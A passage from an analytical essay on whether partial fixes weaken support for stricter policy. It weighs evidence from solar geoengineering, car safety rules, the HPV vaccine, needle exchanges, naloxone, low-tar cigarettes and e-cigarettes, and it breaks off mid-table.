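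The years of resistance to adaptation did harm. Pielke, Prins and colleagues describe officials in the Philippines who were preparing for the sea to rise by 1 to 3 millimetres a year while ignoring groundwater pumping, which was lowering the land by several centimetres a year or more. Here, concern about emissions displaced a remedy for flooding, the reverse of what critics of adaptation had feared.

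There is little sign that resistance to adaptation produced stronger emissions policy. Aldy and Zeckhauser note that global carbon dioxide emissions rose by 60% in the three decades after 1990, when policy focused almost entirely on cutting them. Support for cuts also did not collapse once adaptation became respectable. Governments adopted the Paris Agreement in December 2015, and according to figures in SRM360's *Navigating Plan C*, carbon dioxide emissions grew more slowly in the nine years after it than in the nine years before. Cheap solar and wind power could account for much of that slowdown, so the record is stronger evidence against a collapse than against a modest displacement effect.

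Adaptation is also an unusually poor excuse for inaction, because it is expensive and nobody expects it to prevent all the damage. Aldy and Zeckhauser cite 2018 United Nations estimates that it would require $140 billion to $300 billion a year by 2030, compared with public international funding of about $23 billion at the time. They put the direct cost of solar geoengineering at a tenth to a hundredth of the cost of achieving the same result through emissions cuts and adaptation. Because solar geoengineering is so cheap, it would be much more tempting as a substitute, and we can learn little about its effects from adaptation's fairly harmless record.

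### Is it right to withhold a remedy?

In the earlier example of the leaking chemical works, it would be wrong to withhold the new valves even if more injuries did persuade the council to act. The residents would be suffering for a political purpose, and few of them would have agreed to it. The same reasoning supports giving clean needles to people who inject drugs while legislators argue about drug policy.

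In an online discussion of Antoan, Chiang and colleagues' *Balanced Messaging about Solar Geoengineering does not Reduce Average Support* (2025), the climate engineer Douglas MacMartin argued that opposing research because of moral hazard amounts to saying that rich people won't cut their emissions until they have watched enough poor people die on television. Olaf Corry, who studies the politics of climate engineering, answered that rich people already watch others die of poverty. Corry's reply is fair to make against MacMartin's caricature, but it also suggests that withholding a remedy would be an ineffective way to create pressure.

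*A Critical Examination of the Climate Engineering Moral Hazard and Risk Compensation Concern* (Reynolds, 2015) appeals to consistency, since governments already promote adaptation and other measures that could lead people to cut emissions less, and few critics want to prohibit those. Reynolds also argues that if the aim is to reduce climate risk, combining geoengineering with somewhat smaller emissions cuts could leave people and the environment better off. Geoengineering might even lead to larger cuts, since a society that suffers less climate damage has more money to spend on them.

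Morrow (2014), in *Ethical aspects of the mitigation obstruction argument against climate engineering research*, accepts that an effective remedy might justify somewhat smaller emissions cuts. But reducing the cuts too much, or planning the reduction badly, could make the result worse than if nobody had done the research. This risk matters because the case for geoengineering often starts from political failure. Morrow and Svoboda, in *Geoengineering and Non-Ideal Theory*, explain that the strongest defences of geoengineering rest on the idea that an unjust world may need it to limit harm, even though a just world wouldn't use it. Yet governments that have failed to cut emissions sensibly may also misuse geoengineering.

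The argument against withholding a fix is strongest when the fix already works and helps identifiable people. It is weaker when the fix is still being researched, since stopping the research deprives nobody of help today, though it may later. There are also options between releasing a remedy freely and suppressing it. The Lancaster researcher wants binding international rules for geoengineering research before experiments go ahead, and Bodansky and Parker favour developing ways to link action on solar geoengineering to emissions cuts.

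### Fixes that bind later generations

The people a remedy helps now may not be the ones who bear its burdens. *Ethical anxieties about geoengineering* (2012) identifies "buying time" as the main argument for research in the Royal Society's 2009 report. Whether later generations benefit depends on how people use that time.

*The Geoengineering Put* (2026) gives some reason for pessimism. In its economic model, starting geoengineering lowers the carbon tax. It also holds back research on carbon removal until carbon dioxide in the air reaches 706 parts per million, compared with about 430 today. Because geoengineering reduces climate damage, the model economy delays the work that would let it stop geoengineering safely.

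In *Solar geoengineering, delay, and addiction*, Clark (2025) shows that delaying emissions cuts because of geoengineering follows from ordinary economic reasoning. Closing power stations early is expensive, and a slower transition would save money if geoengineering prevented the extra warming. Models of the cheapest or most beneficial path therefore have slower cuts when geoengineering is available. By Clark's calculation, the extra emissions in one such model come to about 600 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, or 15 years of current emissions. Almost everyone in the debate says that geoengineering should not delay emissions cuts, but some mean only that cuts should not be slower than in these models.

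Clark compares the result to addiction. If a later generation stopped the cooling while the carbon dioxide was still in the air, temperatures would rise rapidly. That generation could not safely stop until it had removed the extra carbon. Removing 30 billion tonnes a year by machine, which is at the upper end of some projections, would take more than half as much energy as the world uses today.

Clark objects to using geoengineering as a reason to emit more, but does not conclude that governments should abandon research or rule out deployment. Reynolds and Clark can therefore agree that a cheap remedy makes slower emissions cuts look rational, and still disagree about whether one generation may save money by committing the next to an enormous task. Needle exchanges don't raise this problem, because a city that closes one does not face a backlog of all the infections it prevented.

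### What to expect if the defenders are right

If the clarion call hypothesis is right, people who hear about an alarming remedy should become more worried about the problem, and their support for strict policies should hold steady or rise. The effect should be stronger for solar geoengineering than for a routine fix, and stronger among people who were complacent to begin with. It should fade as the remedy becomes familiar. If people become more worried but no more willing to accept a costly law, the added worry has little political value.

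If partial fixes raise support for regulation, places that adopt a working fix early should pass strict laws sooner than similar places that don't, especially where the fix makes the law cheaper to obey. Firms that sell the fix should lobby for those laws. If they take the subsidies and then oppose stricter rules, policy sequencing has failed. Places that withhold a fix should be no quicker to pass strict laws than places that provide it.

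## The HPV vaccine and sexual behaviour

Ordinary people's responses to a fix are easier to study than legislators' responses, and researchers have collected a lot of evidence on the vaccine against human papillomavirus (HPV). This virus spreads through sex and causes almost all cervical cancer. The vaccine works best in girls who haven't had sex, so programmes typically offer it between the ages of 9 and 13. After US regulators approved it in 2006, some parents and politicians feared that it would encourage girls to have sex earlier or less carefully. This fear of risk compensation resembles an older argument about cars.

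### Peltzman and car safety

In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman published a study of safety features that the US government had made compulsory in new cars in the 1960s. The economics website Econlib lists seat belts for all occupants, a steering column that absorbs energy in a crash, a stronger windscreen, a dual braking system and a padded instrument panel. Engineering studies implied that road deaths would be 20% higher without such features. Peltzman concluded that the features had not reduced total road deaths. They seemed to have saved some people inside cars but also to have led to more pedestrian deaths and more non-fatal accidents, as one would expect if drivers in safer cars took less care.

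Drivers would have to change their driving a lot to offset the benefit completely. If deaths would be 20% higher without the features, the features should prevent a sixth of the deaths that would otherwise occur. To cancel that benefit, drivers would have to have 20% more crashes of the same severity.

Most later researchers found a much smaller response. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, found some offsetting, but the protection from the devices far outweighed it. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, re-estimated Peltzman's own model with richer data and found little or no offsetting.

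Other economists studied laws that require people to wear seat belts. *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior* (Cohen and Einav, 2003) found that wearing belts reduced deaths by less than the government had estimated, but found no significant evidence of riskier driving. *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities* (Anderson, Liang and Sabia, 2022) extended that analysis to 2019. It found that deaths among people in vehicles fell by 5 to 9% where police could stop a driver just for not wearing a belt.

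Pedestrian and cyclist deaths are the test of Peltzman's theory, because reckless driving endangers these people but a driver's belt doesn't protect them. Anderson and colleagues found no clear change in their death rate after states strengthened their belt laws. When the analysis gave more weight to populous states, however, these deaths rose in three of four versions of the model. Some risk compensation is therefore possible, but not nearly enough to cancel the benefit.

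Peltzman has since called the 1975 study "a primitive piece of work". In Peltzman and Strong's interview *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, he still defends the basic theory and says the continuing debate is about the size of the response in particular cases.

### The dispute over school mandates

In Healio's *HPV vaccination unlikely to promote risky teen sexual behavior* (2015), Anupam Jena, who researched the question, described two forms of the fear about the HPV vaccine. Girls might think sex had become less dangerous, as Peltzman's drivers supposedly thought driving had. Or they might take the offer of a vaccine as a sign that adults expected them to have sex and didn't much mind.

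Both concerns became political when states considered requiring the vaccine for school attendance. In February 2007 Governor Rick Perry of Texas ordered that girls in the sixth grade, who are about 11, be vaccinated. The president of the Texas Eagle Forum, a conservative group, promised to fight the order and said the chances were "very good" that vaccinated girls would be more promiscuous, according to the newspaper The Forward.

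Other opponents had different reasons. The head of the Family Research Council, whom Baptist News Global quoted, argued that schools could hardly justify requiring a vaccine against a sexually transmitted virus, and that Perry had denied parents a say. Focus on the Family, another conservative Christian group, supported the vaccine but opposed the mandate. Fear of promiscuity was therefore only part of the opposition, and we can't tell how many votes it changed.

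Virginia's legislature passed the first mandate that month, while bills in Maryland, Michigan and Mississippi failed or were withdrawn by their sponsors (Tonn, 2007). Texas legislators later overturned Perry's order. By 2011 Virginia and the District of Columbia required the vaccine, but state laws on teaching pupils and informing parents about it were much more common (Education Week, 2011).

Worry about the vaccine's effect on sexual behaviour was fairly common among parents, but it was seldom their reason for refusing the vaccine. Donken, Tami and colleagues (2018), in *Changes in (risk) behavior and HPV knowledge among Dutch girls*, cite surveys in which 16 to 26% of parents mentioned this worry. In British surveys, only 3 to 6% gave it as a reason to refuse.

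### Would girls have a reason to change?

Under Peltzman's theory, a safeguard can make people less cautious only if the danger it removes was making them cautious. Few teenagers are likely to avoid sex because of a cancer that might develop decades later, and the vaccine doesn't prevent pregnancy or HIV, so the theory doesn't predict that vaccination will change their sexual behaviour much.

A larger response would be plausible if girls thought the vaccine also protected them against other infections, and some did. Aujo, Bakeera-Kitaka and colleagues (2014), in *No difference in sexual behavior of adolescent girls*, questioned 200 girls in a Ugandan district with a vaccination programme, and 42.5% thought the vaccine prevented other sexually transmitted diseases. Vaccinated girls in the Netherlands were better informed. In Donken and colleagues' first survey of them, 89% knew that the vaccine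 didn't protect against all sexually transmitted infections, and 97% knew that they still needed condoms.

Aujo and colleagues also compared these Ugandan girls with 200 in a neighbouring district without the programme and found no significant difference in sexual activity. They had planned the study assuming that about 23% of the girls would be sexually active, but only eight of the 400 said they were. With so few, the study could have missed even a large effect.

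### Comparing vaccinated and unvaccinated girls

Researchers can avoid the problem of asking girls about sex by using medical records. *Sexual Activity–Related Outcomes After Human Papillomavirus Vaccination of 11- to 12-Year-Olds* (Bednarczyk, Davis and colleagues, 2012) used the records of a large American health care organization to follow girls for up to three years. Of these girls, 493 had the HPV vaccine at age 11 or 12 and 905 didn't. The study counted any pregnancy, any test for or diagnosis of a sexually transmitted infection, and any counselling about contraception.

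After adjustment for differences between the groups, vaccinated girls had a 29% higher rate of these events. The data were reasonably compatible with anything from an 8% lower rate to an 80% higher one (the 95% confidence interval). Bednarczyk and colleagues concluded that vaccination was not associated with more sexual activity, but the study was too small to determine whether it was.

The outcomes also included contraceptive counselling. Asking a doctor about contraception can be a sign of caution, and a girl whose parents take her for vaccinations may have more chances to ask. The overall gap between the groups was 1.6 events per 100 girls per year, but the gaps in chlamydia and pregnancy were each less than 0.1, so most of the difference must have come from tests, counselling or less common diagnoses.

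Jena and colleagues used a much larger set of insurance claims in *Incidence of sexually transmitted infections after human papillomavirus vaccination among adolescent females* (2015). They compared infections among 21,610 vaccinated and 186,501 unvaccinated American girls aged 12 to 18 in the year before vaccination and the year after.

| Girls with a sexually transmitted infection, per 1,000 | Vaccinated | Unvaccinated |
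|---|---|---|
| Year before | 4.3 | 2.8 |
| Year after | 6.8 | 4.2 |
| Increase per 1,000 | 2.5 | 1.4 |
| Increase in per cent | 56% | 50% |

The first row shows why a simple comparison can mislead. Vaccinated girls already had more infections before vaccination, so the vaccine can't have caused that difference. This is selection bias, which arises when the girls who get a vaccine differ from those who don't in ways that also affect the outcome. For example, a doctor may be more likely to suggest the vaccine to a girl who asks for contraception. The bias can also run the other way, if cautious families are keener on vaccines.

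Jena and colleagues dealt with this by comparing how much infections increased in each group. Infections become more common as girls get older, and they rose by similar percentages in both groups. The odds ratio for the difference in growth was 1.05, with a confidence interval from 0.80 to 1.38, so the difference was not statistically significant.

This conclusion depends partly on comparing percentages. In absolute terms, the gap between the groups widened by about one infection per 1,000 girls. If the vaccinated girls had not had the vaccine, their infection rate might have risen by the same percentage as the other girls' rate, or by the same absolute amount, and we can't tell from the data which. But the vaccinated group had only 241 cases over the two years, so chance could easily explain a difference this small.

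### Mixed results from surveys

Medical claims contain little information about sexual partners or condom use, so some researchers have asked young people directly. Donken and colleagues invited 19,939 Dutch girls aged 16 and 17 to complete a questionnaire every six months for two years. Only 15% answered the first one, and about half of those stayed to the end.

Some of the results look like risk compensation. At the start, 56% of vaccinated girls and 52% of unvaccinated girls had had sex. Two years later the figures were 80% and 71%, so the gap had widened. Among sexually active girls in the final survey, 9% of those vaccinated used a condom every time with a steady partner, compared with 14% of those unvaccinated.

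Other results suggest otherwise. The vaccinated girls reported slightly fewer lifetime sexual partners, and they used condoms with casual partners about as often as the unvaccinated girls did. They used condoms less with steady partners, but this gap already existed at the first survey and did not grow significantly.

Donken and colleagues concluded that the vaccine probably hadn't changed behaviour. Selection is a reasonable explanation for the differences, since vaccinated girls were also more likely to drink alcohol, live in urban areas and use contraceptives. A girl on the pill may see less need for condoms with a steady boyfriend, vaccinated or not. But the first survey took place more than a year after the vaccination campaign began, so it couldn't show how the girls had behaved beforehand. The widening gap in sexual experience is the result that best supports the fear that the vaccine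 would change sexual behaviour.

Smaller surveys haven't convincingly reproduced that result. Brouwer, Delinger and colleagues (2019), in *HPV vaccination has not increased sexual activity or accelerated sexual debut*, studied college-aged men and women in Michigan, 217 of whom knew whether they had been vaccinated. After adjustment, vaccinated participants had about 19% fewer partners per year of sexual activity, a difference on the edge of statistical significance. They may have started having sex somewhat earlier, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out no difference.

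Kumakech, Andersson and colleagues asked 438 young Ugandan women about their sexual behaviour and gave most of them blood tests for HIV and syphilis (*Cervical cancer risk perceptions, sexual risk behaviors and sexually transmitted infections*, 2017). Five years after the vaccine's introduction, vaccinated and unvaccinated women had similar rates of both infections and of risky behaviour. But the researchers included only women who were already sexually active, so they couldn't tell whether the vaccine had led other girls to start having sex.

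### The Ontario cut-off

Giving the vaccine to girls at random would best avoid selection bias, and Ontario came close to doing this by accident. In September 2007 the province began offering free vaccination to girls in grade 8, most of whom turned 13 that year. Girls a year ahead had to pay about C$400 for the vaccine. A girl born on 1 January 1994 was therefore usually eligible for the free programme, while one born a day earlier was not.

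Smith, Kaufman and colleagues (2014), in *Effect of human papillomavirus (HPV) vaccination on clinical indicators of sexual behaviour*, used a regression discontinuity design to test whether the vaccine encouraged risky sex. They studied 260,493 girls born from 1992 to 1995, whose birth year determined whether they qualified for the vaccination programme. Whether a girl is born just before or just after the new year is almost unrelated to her family, character or plans. If the vaccine encouraged risky sex, pregnancies and sexually transmitted infections should therefore jump between the last girls to miss the programme and the first to qualify.

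In every year, girls born from January to March had more pregnancies and infections than girls born later, perhaps because they were older than their classmates. Smith and colleagues accounted for season of birth because otherwise, in a comparison of girls born in December 1993 and January 1994, this pattern would have looked like an effect of the vaccine.

About 6% of the girls became pregnant or caught a sexually transmitted infection other than HPV between grades 10 and 12. Eligibility for the vaccine made no visible difference. The estimated effect was 0.25 fewer cases per 1,000 girls, with an interval from 4.35 fewer to 3.85 more.

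Only 51% of eligible girls had all three doses by the end of grade 9, compared with fewer than 1% of ineligible girls. The effect of vaccination on a girl who received it could therefore be about twice the average effect of eligibility. If eligibility had led to one extra case per 1,000 girls, that would mean about two per 1,000 vaccinated girls. After this correction, Smith and colleagues estimated that vaccination reduced the risk by 4%, with an interval from a 19% reduction to a 14% increase. Bednarczyk's data were compatible with an 80% increase, though for a broader set of outcomes.

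The weaknesses in the design could not easily have hidden a large effect. Doctors may have recorded some genital warts as other infections, and since the vaccine prevents warts, this could have concealed a small rise in the other infections. The results for pregnancy alone, which doesn't have this problem, were similar. The records didn't cover condom use or numbers of partners, so the study could have missed changes in behaviour that didn't lead to a recorded pregnancy or infection.

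The cut-off is also a poor test of the fear that vaccination sends a message of approval. Girls a year too old for the programme went to the same schools and saw the same publicity, so if the message had influenced both groups equally, there would have been no jump at the cut-off. The share of girls who became pregnant fell steadily from 4.3% of those born in 1992 to 3.4% of those born in 1995. This is some evidence against a large effect of this kind, though other changes in teenagers' lives could have caused the fall.

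*Effects of human papillomavirus (HPV) vaccination programmes on community rates* (2025), by Henschke, Bergman and colleagues in the Cochrane network of medical reviewers, is the most recent systematic review. Only six of its 225 studies bear on sexual activity, and more than half of the girls and women in those six were in the Ontario study. According to the reviewers, all six used sexually transmitted infections as the measure of sexual activity. The reviewers found no increase and rated the certainty of this evidence as moderate, the second highest of four levels. They concluded that vaccination "likely does not increase sexual activity".

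### What if vaccinated women skip screening?

A vaccinated woman might also stop going for cervical screening, which detects HPV or abnormal cells before they become cancer. This resembles crowding out more than risk compensation, because she gives up another form of protection but takes no new risk. She still benefits from screening, since the early vaccines covered only the types of HPV that cause about 70% of cervical cancers. In the first survey of the Dutch girls, 58% of the vaccinated and 70% of the unvaccinated knew that the vaccine didn't cover every type. Two years later the figures were 73% and 75%.

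The studies of sexual behaviour can't show how often vaccinated women skip screening, because most participants were teenagers, who were too young to be screened. But lower attendance would not necessarily cancel the benefit of the vaccine. Henschke and colleagues estimate that vaccination by the age of 16 reduces cervical cancer by about 80%. Suppose that 100 women would develop cervical cancer with neither vaccine nor screening, and that regular screening alone would prevent 70 of those cases. With the vaccine but no screening, 20 women would develop cancer, fewer than the 30 with screening alone. With both, the number would fall to six if screening worked equally well on the remaining cases. Vaccinated women may therefore reasonably be screened less often, but those who stop altogether lose considerable protection.

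### Behaviour and support for regulation

The vaccine does not seem to have made girls' sexual behaviour much riskier, and the best-designed study indicates that a large effect on pregnancy or infection is unlikely. In the break-even formula for partial fixes, risk compensation therefore probably does little to reduce *f*, the share of harm that the fix removes. The studies do not estimate *d*, the fall in a stringent policy's chance of passing, because researchers measured sexual behaviour and its consequences, not political support.

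The vaccine would be an awkward test of policy displacement in any case, because no government was about to ban the behaviour that spreads HPV. The dispute was over whether to make the vaccine itself mandatory, and opponents cited the fear of risk compensation as a reason not to. Smith and colleagues also cite research that found fear of promiscuity was a major reason parents refused the vaccine, so exaggerating risk compensation can leave girls without protection against cancer.

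## Harm reduction for drugs and tobacco

Girls who got the HPV vaccine had little reason to change their behaviour. People who inject heroin know that an overdose can kill them within minutes, so a fix that makes injecting safer is a harder test of risk compensation. Drug and tobacco policy also has a longer political record than the vaccine, including low-tar cigarettes, which barely worked and which tobacco companies used to keep customers.

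### Clean needles and HIV

Needle exchanges, also called syringe programmes, give sterile equipment to people who inject drugs and collect their used needles. They are an example of harm reduction, which makes a risky practice less dangerous without requiring people to stop. HIV spreads when people share needles, so exchanges can prevent infections even if nobody injects less.

*Impact of harm minimization interventions on reducing blood-borne infection transmission* (Tonin, Alves da Costa and Fernandez-Llimos, 2024) summarized 33 systematic reviews, most of low quality. One review pooled 12 studies and found a 34% lower risk of HIV among people who used needle exchanges, with a confidence interval from 57% lower to 1% higher. In the better studies, the risk was 58% lower, and the confidence interval did not include zero effect. Results were mixed for hepatitis C, which spreads more easily.

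None of the 12 studies randomly assigned people to a needle exchange. Careful people may be more likely to collect clean needles, which would make the exchanges look more effective than they are. But exchanges also attract people who inject very often, which would bias the results the other way.

### Packham's study of overdose deaths

In *Syringe Exchange Programs and Harm Reduction*, Packham (2022) identified 86 exchanges that opened in 79 US counties between 2009 and 2016, and compared changes in HIV diagnoses and drug deaths there with changes in counties that had no exchange.

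In the main estimates, an exchange reduced HIV diagnoses by about 15% and increased opioid deaths by about 22%. For a typical county, this meant roughly one fewer diagnosis and two or three more deaths a year. If these estimates are right, exchanges caused more deaths than they prevented, which is a worse result than Peltzman claimed for car safety features.

Packham suggests that free equipment makes injecting cheaper and that users meet new people at exchanges, some of whom sell stronger drugs. Opioid-related emergency visits and arrests for possession also rose after exchanges opened. However, nobody observed drug use directly, and arrests depend on police activity.

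The result for deaths was robust. Packham ran the analysis in 105 ways. Opioid deaths rose in all of them, and the increase was significant at the 5% level in 76. Deaths had not been rising unusually fast in these counties before the exchanges opened. The HIV result was less robust, since only 24 of the 105 estimates were significant even at the 10% level.

The most serious objection concerns fentanyl, an opioid many times stronger than heroin, which reached different parts of the United States at different times. Stacey McKenna, who reviewed the paper for R Street, a think tank that supports harm reduction, argues that local health workers may have pushed for an exchange because they saw fentanyl arriving. Deaths would then have risen after the opening whether or not anyone used the exchange. Packham's preferred model compares counties within the same state and year, which accounts for differences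 between states but not for fentanyl reaching one county before its neighbour. The steady trend before the openings doesn't rule this out either, because officials could have acted on the first signs of fentanyl, before deaths rose.

The effect was concentrated among exchanges that opened from 2013 onwards, when fentanyl was spreading. Both explanations predict this. Fentanyl could have made extra injecting deadlier, or it could have caused both the openings and the deaths. County-level data on the drug supply would be the best way to tell which explanation is right. McKenna's other criticisms seem less damaging. For example, the study omitted exchanges that had closed, but Packham found only two closures in the available records.

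McKenna also notes that early exchanges may have lacked naloxone, a drug that reverses opioid overdoses. So even if Packham is right about the deaths, the remedy might be to add naloxone and treatment to exchanges instead of closing them.

### Does naloxone encourage risk?

Economists have made the same complaint about naloxone. Americans once needed a personal prescription for it, but in 2010 Illinois let pharmacists dispense it without one, and other states followed. Doleac and Mukherjee (2018), in *The Moral Hazard of Lifesaving Innovations*, used differences in when states adopted these and similar laws to estimate their effects in cities. They reported that opioid-related emergency visits rose by 15% and opioid-related theft by 30%, and that deaths did not change on average but rose by 14% in the Midwest.

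These figures would not prove that users had become more reckless. Suppose naloxone saves five people who would have died, and each of them overdoses again the next year. There will be five more emergency visits although nobody has become less careful. Doleac and Mukherjee acknowledged that they couldn't separate this effect from moral hazard. In the final version, *The Effects of Naloxone Access Laws on Opioid Abuse, Mortality, and Crime* (2022), they kept the main findings but said that naloxone had "a clear and important role in harm reduction".

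The findings now look unreliable. Alexeev (2026), in *A closer look at Doleac and Mukherjee (2022)*, tried to replicate them and found wrong dates for the laws, invalid statistical tests and internet search data whose origin nobody could verify. After correcting these problems, Alexeev found that naloxone laws did not increase emergency admissions for opioids. Alexeev called the new estimate "a very precise zero" in *Replication Study Refutes Naloxone “Moral Hazard” Paper*, an article in Filter, a magazine that favours harm reduction. The new estimate removes the main statistical support for the moral hazard claim, though it doesn't show whether the laws saved lives.

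The evidence on whether the early laws reduced deaths is mixed. Rees and colleagues, in *With a Little Help from My Friends*, used state data up to 2014 and found that the laws reduced opioid deaths by 9 to 11%. NBER's *Policy Changes and Pharmaceutical Innovation Combine to Increase Naloxone Access* (2025) describes later work by Peet, Powell and Pacula, who found no effect on deaths until a naloxone nasal spray went on sale in 2016. Before then, bystanders usually needed training to inject naloxone, and few people picked it up from pharmacies. Laws adopted after the spray arrived reduced deaths from heroin and other non-synthetic opioids by 39%.

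The same researchers found no reduction in deaths from fentanyl, which one dose of naloxone often fails to reverse. Fentanyl was also replacing heroin in those years, so the changing drug supply might explain some of the fall in heroin deaths. But Doleac and Mukherjee's data ended in 2015. If little naloxone reached people under the early laws, that would explain why they found no fall in deaths, without assuming that people took more risks.

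*Injection Drug Use Frequency Before and After Take-Home Naloxone Training* (Colledge-Frisby, Rathnayake and colleagues, 2023) tested risk compensation more directly. It followed 189 people in and around Melbourne who injected drugs, and compared each person's behaviour before and after training in how to use naloxone. After adjustment, participants injected 9% less often after the training, with an interval from 31% less to 20% more. They also didn't use drugs alone more often, which matters because someone who has overdosed needs another person to give the naloxone. The study is too small to exclude a modest increase in risk, but a large one looks unlikely. People also have a reason not to rely on naloxone, since it brings on withdrawal, which is unpleasant.

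### Treatment and the politics of needle exchange

Needle exchange could still do harm by crowding out treatment. A city might decide that handing out needles is enough, or users might feel less need to quit. The available studies mostly address the second possibility.

*Three decades of research in substance use disorder treatment* (Jakubowski, Fowler and Fox, 2023) reviewed 51 articles and concluded that people who use needle exchanges are more likely to enter treatment. In a Seattle study, new exchange users were about five times as likely to start methadone, an opioid that doctors prescribe in place of heroin, as people who had never used an exchange. That estimate is imprecise, with a confidence interval from 1.4 to almost 18 times. The difference may also partly reflect a greater readiness to accept treatment among people who seek out an exchange.

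The share of needle-exchange clients who enter treatment depends heavily on what treatment is available. Packham reports that only 1% of clients at an exchange in Portsmouth, Ohio, accepted a referral. At a Baltimore exchange, 139 of 2,659 clients asked for methadone treatment and 39 entered it. Clients there mentioned a lack of insurance, distance and a shortage of places as obstacles. According to the *Malmö Treatment Referral and Intervention Study*, 96% of the clients in a trial in Malmö, Sweden, started treatment when staff arranged rapid transfers to methadone or a similar drug. These clients had volunteered for a treatment study, so the figure doesn't apply to everyone who collects needles, but it does show that using an exchange doesn't necessarily make people unwilling to be treated.

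Naloxone may help in the same way. According to the Cato Institute's brief on work by Peet and colleagues, treatment for opioid addiction increased in states with access laws after the nasal spray went on sale.

There is much less evidence on whether needle exchanges take money from treatment, because researchers have usually counted patients rather than tracked treatment budgets. One hint comes from the United States, where Congress barred federal funding for needle exchange for most of the period from 1988 to 2015. If exchanges had been taking money from treatment, the ban should have protected treatment funding. Yet the Baltimore clients who reported a shortage of treatment places did so while the ban was in force.

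It is also hard to find a strict drug law that syringe exchanges displaced. Possessing heroin was already a crime when the exchanges opened, and it generally still is. Oregon removed criminal penalties for possession in 2020 but restored them in 2024. More often, strict policy has blocked harm reduction. *Messages Underpinning Backlash to U.S. Harm Reduction Policy* (McKenna, 2025) describes states and towns repealing or restricting syringe programmes. Psychiatric News reported that a July 2025 executive order halted federal funding for harm reduction.

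In June 2026, the University of Colorado Anschutz announced a simulation of the five-year effects of funding cuts to syringe programmes. Its worst case was 39,600 extra deaths, including 15,600 from overdoses. The simulation can't settle the dispute with Packham, because its death count depends on the effects the programmes are assumed to have.

### Low-tar cigarettes

Tobacco companies promoted filters heavily in the 1950s, after researchers linked smoking to lung cancer. Filtered brands grew from about 1% of American cigarette sales in 1950 to about half in 1960. Companies then competed to advertise low levels of tar, the mixture of particles in smoke that contains many cancer-causing substances.

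In 1967 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices advertising, began testing cigarettes on a machine. The machine took a two-second, 35-millilitre puff once a minute until the cigarette had burned down to a fixed length, and a laboratory then weighed the tar. By this measure, the tar from the average American cigarette fell from about 38 milligrams in the mid-1950s to about 12 in the late 1990s.

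Much of that improvement came from changes that affected the machine more than the smoker. Manufacturers put tiny holes in the filter, which let in air and diluted each puff. Smokers often covered the holes with their lips or fingers. They also wanted a certain amount of nicotine, so when the smoke was weaker they took bigger and more frequent puffs or smoked more cigarettes. Canada later introduced a harsher test with blocked holes and a 55-millilitre puff every 30 seconds. That draws 110 millilitres a minute, about three times as much as the American test, and the smoke is less diluted because the holes are blocked.

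Smokers drew harder because they were addicted to nicotine, not because they felt safer, as Peltzman's drivers did. But feeling safer did give them a reason not to quit. In a survey that Lynn Kozlowski and colleagues published in 1998, 39% of people who smoked light cigarettes and 58% of those who smoked ultra-lights said they did so to reduce their risks without giving up smoking.

The health benefit was small at best. A 2004 study in the *BMJ* by Jeffrey Harris and colleagues found similar risks of lung cancer death among Americans who smoked medium-tar, low-tar and very-low-tar filtered cigarettes. The risk was 44% higher for men and 64% higher for women who smoked high-tar cigarettes without filters, so the earliest design changes may have helped. But the US Surgeon General concluded in 2014 that changes in cigarette design since the 1950s had increased the risk of adenocarcinoma, one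 type of lung cancer.

The companies knew much of this long before their customers did. A 1975 Philip Morris study found that people smoking Marlboro Lights took in as much smoke as they would have from regular Marlboros. The next year Ernest Pepples, a lawyer at Brown & Williamson, wrote that most smokers of filtered cigarettes were getting at least as much tar and nicotine as before, although they had switched for their health. A 1977 marketing paper at British American Tobacco proposed using both claims and the mere perception of low tar to reassure smokers.

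In 2006 Gladys Kessler, a federal judge in Washington, ruled after a civil trial that the major American tobacco companies had committed fraud. She found that they had known light cigarettes were unlikely to be safer but had promoted them as less harmful in order to keep people smoking. Her judgment banned words such as "light" and "low tar" on packs. An appeals court upheld most of it in 2009.

### Did low tar delay regulation?

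Kessler's findings about light cigarettes mainly concern how they reassured smokers who might otherwise have quit. The evidence on whether they also reassured governments is more circumstantial.

Governments pursued a safer cigarette as policy. From 1968 the US National Cancer Institute ran a programme to develop less hazardous cigarettes, with industry scientists among its advisers. British health officials negotiated lower tar levels with manufacturers. In 1981 the Surgeon General advised smokers who could not quit to switch to low-tar brands, provided that they didn't smoke more or inhale more deeply. Few smokers could have known whether they were meeting that condition. Officials put time and authority into these efforts that they could have used to reduce smoking.

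Yet stricter laws did pass in these years. Congress required health warnings in 1965 and banned cigarette advertising on television and radio from 1971. States began restricting smoking in public places during the 1970s. The share of American adults who smoked fell from 42% in 1965 to about 25% in 1990.

The industry also resisted regulation through lobbyists, allies from tobacco-growing states and decades of disputing the science. When the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) tried to regulate cigarettes in 1996, the companies sued, and the Supreme Court ruled in 2000 that Congress had not given the agency that power. Low-tar cigarettes played no part in that legal question. They probably made it easier to delay regulation, but nobody can say by how many years.

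The fraud eventually helped bring about regulation. In 2009 Congress gave the FDA authority over tobacco and required companies to prove any claim of reduced risk before making it. Congress also banned "light" and similar labels, so Marlboro Lights became Marlboro Gold.

### E-cigarettes and tobacco law

Many people in tobacco control regard e-cigarettes as a repeat of low-tar cigarettes. E-cigarettes heat a liquid, usually containing nicotine, into a vapour that people inhale, without burning tobacco. The large tobacco companies sell them, and makers present them as a safer choice for smokers. But the evidence differs from that for low-tar cigarettes, because researchers have tested whether e-cigarettes help people stop smoking.

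In a trial reported in 2019, Peter Hajek and colleagues randomly assigned 886 people at English stop-smoking services to e-cigarettes or to nicotine replacement, such as patches and gum. Both groups had counselling. After a year, 18% of the e-cigarette group had stopped smoking, compared with 10% of the other group. A Cochrane review updated in 2025 pooled seven such trials and found that e-cigarettes produced about four more quitters for every 100 people than nicotine replacement did.

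Most of these people switched from one source of nicotine to another. In Hajek's trial, 80% of those who quit with e-cigarettes were still using them a year later. A Swiss trial that Reto Auer and colleagues published in 2024 found that e-cigarettes helped people stop smoking but left fewer of them free of nicotine, 20% against 34% in the comparison group. Vaping exposes people to much lower levels of toxins than smoking does, though nobody knows the effects of vaping for forty years. The trials also can't show how many teenagers who would never have smoked take up vaping.

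If e-cigarettes displaced strict tobacco laws, countries that permit e-cigarettes should have weaker tobacco laws than countries that ban them, but the evidence for this is mixed.

| Country | E-cigarettes | Laws on cigarettes |
|---|---|---|
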